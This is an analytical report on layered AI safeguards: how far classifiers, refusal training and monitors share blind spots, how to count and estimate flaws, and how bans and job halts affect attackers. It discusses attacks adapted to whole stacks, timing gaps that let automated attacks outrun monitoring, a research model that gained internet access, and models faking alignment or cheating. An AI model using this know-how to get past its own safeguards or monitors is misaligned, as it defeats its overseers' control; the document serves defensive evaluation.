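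The result for the rules is encouraging but doesn't prove independence. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and for one pairing of rules and judge, the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. On a dataset from another team, the pairings were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of the attacks were adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

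A layer that fails independently can still miss many of the actions it should block. On a set of actions in areas the rules weren't designed for, the rules missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. Even if two layers fail independently, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against attackers who did adapt. They ran the same attack three times on a model with no safeguards and compared which harmful requests succeeded each time. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62, and the test could not reliably detect a higher correlation between pairs of safeguards. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards came from the requests, which varied in how easy they were to get answered. An evaluator could easily mistake the effect of that variation for safeguards sharing the same weaknesses. Adjusting for request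 difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything.

This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation better than the idea that each pair of safeguards has its own shared flaw. Under either explanation, the attacker still benefits if an easy request gets past every layer.

#### Failure modes shared by training techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether techniques for making AI systems safe through their training or design fail independently. They calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

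Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. One is that a model starts pretending to share its trainers' goals early in its development. They judged that training a model on feedback from another AI and training it on feedback from a weaker supervisor are vulnerable to the same six failure modes, and that training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. Representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to only two of the seven.

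The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Marking two techniques as vulnerable to the same condition doesn't show how often they would fail together. Most of the failure modes involve models with dangerous goals of their own rather than people misusing a model. Still, the analysis gives a reason to doubt that training the same model with a second kind of feedback adds an independent layer.

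### How to check a stack for independence

The test suggested for Gemini works for any stack of layers. The evaluator records every layer's result on the same candidates, even after one layer has blocked them, then multiplies the layers' separate miss rates and compares the product with the share of candidates that all the layers missed.

An output classifier has nothing harmful to catch when the model refuses, so a developer can run the prompts through a copy of the model without refusal training and show the classifier that copy's answers. Those answers may differ from the deployed model's, so the evaluator should also report how the classifier did on the deployed model's own answers.

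Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 candidates through a three-layer stack. The input classifier misses 400 (4%), the model fails to refuse 1,000 (10%), and the output classifier misses 500 (5%).

| Layers that all missed the candidate | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and refusal training | 40 | 41 |
| Refusal training and output classifier | 50 | 52 |
| Input classifier and output classifier | 20 | 220 |
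| All three | 2 | 22 |

Full bypasses are eleven times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. An attacker drawing from the same pool needs about 455 tries on average, rather than the 5,000 expected under independence. Pairwise comparisons trace the problem to the two classifiers, which miss many of the same attacks. Refusal training fails almost independently of both. By Yang's formula, the three layers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

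The evaluator's next step is to find out what the 220 attacks have in common. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 candidates concern one subject, and on those the input classifier misses 300 and the output classifier misses 350. If the classifiers failed independently within that subject, they would both miss 500 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 210. On the other 9,500 candidates, they miss 100 and 150, so independent failures there would add about two more. The total would be about 212, so the subject explains nearly all of the overlap.

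An attacker can choose the subject, so it would be misleading to report only that the classifiers are independent once the subject is taken into account. Within this subject, the chance of a full bypass is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 4.2%, so an attacker who noticed the pattern would need about 24 tries on average. An evaluator can't tell from the log whether one gap in the training data caused both classifiers' misses. To find out, the developer would have to make a narrow repair and rerun the saved prompts, as when counting flaws.

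Small correlations matter too. For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01% of attacks. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this joint miss rate to about 0.11%. The same correlation raises the joint rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. Evaluators should therefore report the joint miss rate and not just describe the correlation as low.

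#### Mistakes in recording the results

Evaluators should run the same prompts on the model without any safeguards. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through on nearly all of 800 shared prompts. Two of the four had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other because neither had blocked any prompts. The comparison with the unprotected model revealed this, since both also matched it perfectly. Without that comparison, the correlation could have been mistaken for a serious shared flaw.

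Testers also need to settle the rules for scoring verdicts before the test. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions depended on whether those actions counted as caught. They aren't caught if nobody is available to review them.

Yang also recommends recording which version of a model produced each verdict. In 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge, the version that responded was not the one requested. Those batches were spread unevenly across the datasets, so an evaluator who hadn't noticed might have mistaken the effect of the model change for a difference between kinds of attack.

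#### What a log can't establish

A sample of ordinary size can reveal strong dependence but can't confirm extreme reliability. To show that no more than one candidate in a million gets past all the layers, an evaluator would need to test about three million candidates and find no full bypass. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue more generally that experiments can't justify the independence assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low. They also think subjective arguments are too weak to replace the missing evidence.

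A log also records how layers respond to a fixed set of prompts, but attackers can adapt to the whole stack, so the evaluator has to attack the assembled system as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the two approaches on a six-layer stack without the guard model. When they attacked each layer separately, 47% of harmful requests succeeded against all six. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% succeeded. The best single layer let through 65%, so combining the layers lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 points expected from the separate tests.

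The choice of attack can matter even more. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), the STACK study, reports that an attack designed for layered pipelines succeeded 71% of the time, while one not designed for them succeeded 0% of the time.

### Design choices that reduce shared flaws

The most direct way to reduce shared flaws is to give the layers different evidence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protection systems use different physical measurements, technologies and signal paths. For example, a failure in a detector's cooling may show up in the flow, pressure or temperature readings. An AI stack could likewise combine text classifiers and probes with fixed rules for the actions an agent tries to take. Yang's results support combining rules with a language model, provided the rules cover the relevant kind of harm. Adding a second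 language model from a different company provides much less diversity.

Developers can also train the layers on different examples, so that a subject missing from one set isn't missing from all of them. Separate teams could write the sets, but people working separately still make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The evaluator should therefore test the classifiers on a third set of examples that neither team has seen.

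Repairs can make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. The same could happen if a developer adds every newly discovered jailbreak to the training data of every classifier. Each classifier would miss fewer attacks, but they might all miss the same remaining ones. The repair would usually still be worthwhile because fewer attacks would get through overall. But the developer should measure the joint miss rate again afterwards, because it may not have fallen as much as the separate rates.

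When choosing a new layer, a developer should look at what it catches that the existing layers miss. Yang tried adding either the rule layer or the remaining judge to each of the four possible stacks of three AI judges. Across the four stacks, the rules caught a total of 86 cases that the stacks had missed, and the remaining judge caught 22, counting referrals to a human as misses. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks caught nothing more because other layers already blocked those attacks.

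Developers can also limit what attackers learn about the layers in two ways. McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which layer blocked a request. In the example at the start, this could raise the number of tries an attacker needs from 300 to a million. They also advise developers to keep the models they use as input and output filters separate from any they release to the public.

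Adding layers usually increases refusals of harmless requests, which limits how many layers a developer can use. Alotaibi and Ahmed's unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, while their seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused on its own. A developer who can use only two or three layers therefore has more reason to choose ones that miss different attacks.

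## Judging whether repairs make flaws scarcer

A developer who repairs a flaw in a safeguard stack needs to know how much harder the repair makes the attacker's job. Removing one of five flaws is real progress, but an attacker who loses one of fifty thousand can soon find another. Software engineers have debated the same problem for more than twenty years, and they have far better records to draw on.

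### Sparse or dense flaws

In 2014 the US government was debating whether its agencies should report the software flaws they found or keep them secret for spying. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier (2014) argued that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If flaws are sparse, defenders can find and fix most of them, so every repair improves security. If they are plentiful, two countries that search the same software will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones that one country found barely slows the other.

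Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still wanted the government to report almost all of them, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. If one person has just found a flaw, somebody else may soon find it too, so it is worth repairing even if thousands of obscure flaws remain.

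The same reasoning applies to flaw density in AI safeguards. Suppose 2% of candidate attacks get through a stack of safeguards. One common flaw accounts for 1.5 percentage points of that, and fifty rare flaws account for 0.01 points each. Repairing the common flaw raises the average number of tries an attacker needs from 50 to 200, while repairing one rare flaw raises it only to about 50.25. A developer who reports only the number of flaws repaired counts both repairs equally.

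Dan Geer, a security researcher, proposed that the US government buy up newly discovered flaws and fix them all, which could work only if flaws are fairly scarce. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in heavily studied projects such as OpenSSL and Chrome, so repairs there help. But it also argues that the world has so much code, and programmers change it so fast, that attackers as a group never run out of flaws. A safeguard stack resembles those heavily studied projects only while it stays the same, because each new model or retrained classifier can bring new flaws.

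### What the bug records show

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether years of repairs had made flaws scarcer. Using public records up to May 2003, he checked whether people reported fewer flaws in a given version of each of four operating systems as it aged. He found no clear downward trend in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the assumptions most favourable to repair, people would find half of the flaws in about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no decline in the supply at all.

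Rescorla also considered the harm from publishing a repair, which reveals the flaw to attackers while many users take months to install the fix. If repairs hardly shrink the supply of flaws, that harm may exceed the benefit. This objection is much weaker for an AI model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can update the safeguards for everyone at once without describing the flaw. It still applies to models with public weights, since nobody can recall the old copies.

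Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, suspected that Rescorla's database recorded the age of flaws badly, so they traced each flaw by hand through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 62% were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. Progress was still slow, as the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported it.

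In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer. Counts of reported flaws can exaggerate such a decline, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases.

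None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or with what skill. A fall in reports could therefore mean fewer flaws or less searching.

OpenSSL shows how much the number of flaws found depends on effort. After Heartbleed the project became far more active, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody has searched hard. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That fits the idea that counts depend on effort, although a surge of flaws could also draw in more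 people.

Similarly, a developer who receives fewer jailbreak reports after a repair can conclude little from the drop without also knowing how many attempts people made.

### Whether the supply can run out

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that there will always be more flaws to find. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine in advance whether any given program will eventually stop. Spring reasons that a general method for identifying every insecure state of every program would also solve Turing's problem, so no such method can exist. Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's imaginary ones, but their programs can still have far too many states to check. For a program using 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory, the number of possible states has more than eight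 billion digits.

This is a good argument that nobody can confirm that an ordinary program has no flaws left. It is a weaker argument that every program contains another flaw, and it doesn't show that the next flaw would be easy to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make each new flaw take more effort to find than it is worth to an attacker. AI developers can't check every possible prompt either, so this question is also more useful to them than whether any flaws remain. A repair can be valuable even if many flaws remain, provided it makes the next bypass much harder.

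### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can in principle also estimate the number of flaws in a safeguard stack. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch. For flaws, suppose two teams search the same stack without talking to each other. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists.

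The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, then its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = first team's flaws × second team's flaws / flaws in common = 20 × 30 / 6 = 100

Together, the teams found 44 different flaws, so about 56 remain unfound. Because the teams found so few of the same flaws, luck affects the estimate a lot. An overlap of 4 would have given a total of 150, and an overlap of 9 a total of 67.

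Geer suggested trying this on software by having three or more independent teams test the same target. Commenters on Schneier's 2015 post *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* raised several objections to the idea. Spring rejects the method for fuzzing, in which a program is fed huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks it.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. The next table splits the same search results into easy and hard flaws.

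| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Both teams find | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 200 | 100 |

Estimating the two groups of flaws separately gives a total of 220, more than twice the pooled estimate of 100. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap between their findings and lowers the pooled estimate. Pooled estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

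The teams also have to search independently. If they use the same tools, they will find many of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low, while dividing the work between them will make the estimate too high. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their model to focus on a different file so that the copies wouldn't keep reporting the same bug. This helps find bugs, but it would make a capture-recapture estimate unusable.

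The stack must stay the same until both teams have finished, because the second team can't find flaws that the developer has already repaired. Somebody also has to decide which flaws on the two lists are the same, and the best test is whether one narrow repair stops both attacks. Counting 12 matches instead of 6 would lower the estimated total from 100 to 50.

One of Schneier's readers noted that the method is better at showing that flaws are plentiful than that they are scarce. A small overlap between the flaws found by good, independent teams suggests that many remain. If the overlap is large, it shows only that few remain that today's tools can find, and new tools can make hard-to-find flaws easy to find.

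A developer can check the estimate by repairing the 44 known flaws and bringing in a third team as good as the second. If 56 flaws remain, the third team should find about 17 of them. If it finds 30, as the second team did, the repairs have barely made flaws scarcer. But if the stack really had the 220 flaws in the table, the third team would find about 20, even though about three times as many flaws would remain. Capture-recapture may therefore predict the next team's results fairly well while getting the total badly wrong.

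#### How often attackers find the same flaw

For a defender, the most important overlap is between the flaws they find and the flaws attackers find. A reader of Schneier's post explained that repairs help even when flaws are dense, as long as both sides find the same ones, but do little if they find different ones, even when flaws are sparse.

Measured overlap between the flaws that different parties find is small. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* describes a RAND study in which foreign governments and other intruders discovered only 5.7% of zero-day flaws over a year. If that rate stayed constant, they would need about 12 years to discover half of them. At that rate, repairing a randomly chosen secret flaw rarely deprives an attacker of anything. But the average doesn't show that several parties can find some flaws, such as Heartbleed, at about the same time, and the study predates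 AI models that can search for flaws themselves.

### Better search makes the same code look denser

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code. Anthropic reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2025. In April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws after searching with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*.

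Firefox can't have gained so many flaws in a few weeks, so nearly all the newly found ones must have been there already, missed by everyone who had searched before. The two searches may have differed in size as well as skill, so the jump from 22 to 271 flaws doesn't measure how much better the newer model is.

Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. If flaw density is measured as the share of runs that caused at least a mild crash, it more than doubled, from about 4% to over 8%, even though the code was identical.

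#### Two exploits and 181

Anthropic's best-known Firefox figures instead measure how well its models turn known bugs into working exploits. Opus 4.6 did this twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic then made the task into a benchmark, on which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The tests ran without Firefox's sandbox, so none of these exploits was a complete attack on a real browser.

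The number 181 counts successful exploits, not separate flaws. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark had 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. Almost all the successful runs exploited the same two bugs, whichever crash they started from. This suggests that fixing two bugs could stop most of the attacks, even though the number of exploits alone would suggest that the browser had many flaws.

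It also suggests that copies of one model rediscover the flaws other copies have found at a far higher rate than RAND's 5.7% a year. If attackers and defenders use the same model, a defender who searches first may repair many of the flaws that attackers would have found. The defender loses this advantage once attackers get a better model.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Exploitation may be the more important change. In a 2019 USENIX column, Geer relayed Dave Aitel's argument that the world had plenty of flaws but too few people who could turn them into weapons. A model that can do this work removes that shortage, even if it finds no new flaws.

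#### Old bugs in a careful project

OpenBSD, where Ozment and Schechter had seen reports decline, also still had a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. Mythos Preview found it when Carlini and colleagues ran the model a thousand times on the system, for under $20,000 in total. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the cost of finding a flaw has to include the failed searches.

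These discoveries don't show that the earlier repairs were wasted. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to clear out the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that attackers will need computing power to find. He lists the number of those subtle flaws as an unknown. Repairs may also fall behind discoveries. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini's team had found. Geer had warned in 2019 that AI might find bugs faster than people could fix them.

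A flaw density for AI safeguards needs a date and a description of the search. To judge a repair, a tester should use the same search method on the old and new versions. Otherwise a better search of the new version could hide a successful repair, or a worse one could make a useless repair look successful.

### What the retrained classifier removed

Anthropic says its repair after the Fable 5 dispute blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but that figure leaves out a lot. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The system sends blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

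The announcement doesn't say how many prompts the 99% is based on, or whether they included wordings that weren't in the classifier's training data. If Anthropic reused the reported prompts, the classifier may have learned little more than to recognize them. If Anthropic tested new versions, the figure is good evidence that the repair removed the flaw behind the technique. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the reported behaviour, which suggests that the repair covers more than a few exact prompts. But the 99% applies to only one technique, so it can't show that the repair removed a whole class of flaws.

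A retest on fresh candidates could distinguish these possibilities. The table gives the result to expect in each case.

| What the repair removed | Reported prompts | New wordings of the technique | Related techniques that use other flaws | Random candidates from the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Blocked | Still work | Still work | Success rate unchanged |
| One flaw | Blocked | Blocked | Still work | Falls by that flaw's share |
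| A class of flaws | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Falls by the share of the whole class |

The last column measures the change in flaw density. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 random candidates that nobody used in training and runs them on both versions of the stack. On the old version, 40 work, a density of 2%. If 38 work on the new version, the repair has hardly reduced the density, even if it blocks every prompt in the original report. If 10 work, the density has fallen to 0.5%, and an attacker drawing from the same pool needs four times as many tries.

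Testing both versions with the same candidates also reveals new flaws. A fall from 40 to 10 could mean the repair stopped 35 attacks and let through 5 that had failed before. The tester should examine those 5, because retraining can make a classifier worse at subjects it used to handle well.

Retesting saved jailbreaks can make a repair look more effective than it is. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that works half the time may be saved because it happened to work once. If a tester reruns 100 such prompts, about 50 will fail even if the safeguards haven't changed. The tester can correct for this by also rerunning the saved prompts on the old version.

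Attackers will also adapt to the repair, and testing with a fixed pool can't measure this. The tester should therefore also give a red team the same number of attempts against each version.

Published before-and-after tests of AI safeguards are rare. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. Anthropic gives no success rates from the center's tests, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the repair made. FAR.AI's leaderboard allows a rough comparison. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the model itself changed between the two tests, along with any safeguards around it.

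### The cost in false alarms

Anthropic advises checking that a software repair has removed the bug and that the program still does its job. For a classifier, the second check is whether harmless requests still get through. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one, but Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement.

Outside measurements are hard to use as a baseline. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 even before the repair, because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was already 100%, so the benchmark couldn't show an increase. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used harmless multiple-choice questions and ran Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that the classifier can change while the model stays the same, so its results describe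 a single point in time.

Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can affect many people, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a repair raises the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks from 1% to 3%. The repair can stop at most 100 more harmful requests, but it blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones. It could still be worthwhile if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, but a 99% block rate for harmful requests doesn't show how many harmless requests are also blocked.

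The extra false alarms may also mean that retraining only made the classifier stricter. To check, the developer can lower the old classifier's blocking threshold until it also blocks 3% of harmless requests, then run the fresh attacks on both classifiers. If the old one now stops as many attacks as the new one, the repair only widened the safety margin. If the new one stops more, retraining has made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

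How much a developer can improve that separation depends on the subject. Anthropic says harmful and beneficial uses of biology are often hard to tell apart, because researchers studying a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. A classifier given only the request may be unable to distinguish such a researcher from an attacker, however many examples the developer adds.

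## Adding monitoring and human oversight to the count

A person who can see everything an account has asked for has more evidence than a classifier that processes one request. Developers therefore monitor accounts, ban users, send suspicious cases to human reviewers and halt jobs that go wrong. These safeguards fit badly into a count of flaws. A classifier either blocks an output or lets it through, so an attacker needs a way past it. Monitoring may let the output through and lead to a ban the next day, when the attacker may already have everything they wanted.

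### Preventing, detecting and responding

A layer prevents harm if it stops a harmful request or action before it takes effect, as refusal training and classifiers do. A layer detects if it alerts somebody to an attempt, and it responds if it acts on the alert, for example by banning the account. Monitoring and bans together add at most one flaw to *k*, because an attacker who escapes the monitoring also escapes the ban, and an alert stops nothing unless it leads to a response.

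Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside Fable 5's classifiers. Offline monitoring checks for misuse after the model has answered. Access controls prevent harm only from people who don't already have access. Anthropic expects to keep blocking work such as exploit development on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors". If it did this by vetting customers, an outsider would have to get through the vetting as well as the other layers, while an approved customer would face only the other layers. The same stack could have a *k* of 3 for the outsider and 2 for the customer.

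OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with a response. If one fails, OpenAI intends the others to prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene. Of these three effects, only preventing the harm clearly adds to *k*.

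OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, the company relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring, and after public release it adds investigations of past use. A value of *k* for the public product therefore doesn't apply to the same model inside the company.

### How bans change the odds

The earlier estimates of how many tries a bypass takes assumed that nobody bans the attacker. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *q*. Let *P* be the chance that an account succeeds before it is banned. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back at the start:

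*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*P*

Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.05, *P* is about 2%. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. With 50 independent accounts, an attacker's chance of succeeding with at least one rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0196)^50, or about 63%. The table keeps *p* at 0.001 and varies *q*.

| Chance that a failure leads to a ban (*q*) | Average attempts per account | Success with 1 account | Success with 50 accounts |
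|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 9% | 99% |
| 5% | 20 | 2% | 63% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 10% |

In every row, the chance of success with one account is *p* multiplied by the average number of attempts the account gets. This holds for other ban rules too, as long as *p* stays the same. A developer who banned every account at its twentieth failure would also hold the attacker to about 2%. An evaluator therefore needs to know only the average number of attempts per account, not the ban rule.

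With bans, the attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but has to spread them over about 51 accounts. If a new account costs $2, the bans add about $100 to the cost of the attack. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $200, the bans add about $10,000. FAR.AI's formula for the cost to jailbreak has no term for replacing banned accounts, so it understates the cost of attacking a developer who bans accounts quickly.

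Bans also make independent layers more valuable. With a 5% chance of a ban after each failure, an attacker would need about 50,000 accounts to make the million tries in the earlier example of three independent layers, but about six to make the 100 tries for a shared flaw.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a ban takes effect before the next attempt. Offline monitoring is slower than that, and an automated attack may make many attempts in the meantime. If the attacker makes 100 more attempts after triggering the ban but before it takes effect, the chance of success with one account rises from 2% to about 11%. With 1,000 more attempts it rises to about 64%, so slow monitoring may barely hinder an automated attack even if it never misses an attacker.

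The 63% figure also assumes that a ban on one account doesn't expose the others, but investigators may be able to link them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse after a model's release, and that they can gather evidence across several accounts. If the attacker uses the 50 accounts one after another, and each ban has a 10% chance of leading investigators to all the rest, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 17%.

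The formula keeps *p* constant, but an attacker who has watched hundreds of attempts fail may learn to choose better ones, and can take that knowledge to a new account. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can use it from any account until the developer repairs the flaw, so detecting a successful attack is worthwhile even when it is too late to stop that attack.

Developers can't raise *q* as far as they like, because they would ban more harmless users. If each harmless request carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken ban, a customer who sent 1,000 of them in a year would have nearly a 10% chance of losing their account. Having a person check each case before any ban would reduce the mistakes but give attackers more time.

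### When detection counts as another flaw

Detection adds a required flaw if it reliably leads to a response before the harm is done. If one answer contains everything the attacker needs, the harm is done when the attacker reads it, and a ban an hour later doesn't change *k*.

The count is less clear for longer projects. Suppose an attacker has a working jailbreak and needs forty answers, with a 5% chance of a ban after each one. They should expect about two bans. If they can open a new account and carry on from the last answer, they need about two extra accounts but not another flaw. If a ban ends the project for good, they have about a 14% chance of finishing by luck, so monitoring that weak still isn't a barrier that every attacker needs a way around. If the chance of a ban were 50% per answer, almost nobody would finish by luck, and it would be fair to add one to *k*.

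| What the attacker wants | When oversight acts | Does it add a flaw to *k*? |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | After the answer | No |
| Forty answers, with a new account after each ban | Between answers | No, but the attacker needs more accounts |
| Forty answers, with no way back after a ban | Between answers | Yes, if monitoring catches nearly all such projects |
| A change to software that a person must approve | Before the change | Yes, if the reviewer would recognize the harm |

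The last row shows that human oversight can prevent harm as well as detect it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction for the models Anthropic uses internally. It lists reviews of proposed code changes as a blocking intervention, along with isolation and blocking classifiers, and covers asynchronous monitoring separately. It also separates reversible from irreversible threats. Late detection is much more useful against a reversible threat, since staff may be able to undo a bad code change but can't take back dangerous instructions someone has copied.

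An evaluator should therefore count unreliable or late monitoring in the ban formula but not in *k*. Counting it in both would credit the developer twice for the same protection.

### Whether a halt comes in time

A system that halts a running model can prevent harm if every step, from noticing a problem to stopping the output, is completed before the harm occurs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, the models' output stops too. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt also works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

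The 35 seconds cover only the last step. On September 20, 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. If most of those hours were spent deciding what to do, a faster halt would have saved little time. OpenAI now has jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a human decision in that case.

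Two press reports on the plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* differ on how quickly the company's monitoring led to action in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, describes the 30 minutes as the time the system has to issue an alert after detecting something. The difference matters for the count because only a deadline for halting limits how long a harmful process can run after an alert. eWeek also reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing on top of the jobs it monitors.

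Control Room covers research jobs, so it shouldn't raise *k* for an outsider misusing a public model. It deals with a different danger, in which the model itself may be the adversary, and the ban formula doesn't apply there. The model may know which layers surround it. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so their attempts may be related, and fifty copies can't be counted as fifty independent accounts. Some models are also harder to monitor than others, so the same monitor may catch less when the developer changes the model. For example, OpenAI says a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

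### Layers that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can test a classifier by sending it prompts, but monitoring inside a company is harder to test, and they usually have to rely on what the developer tells them. Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behavior the company never intended. The evaluation group METR published a review of that argument in October.

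In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

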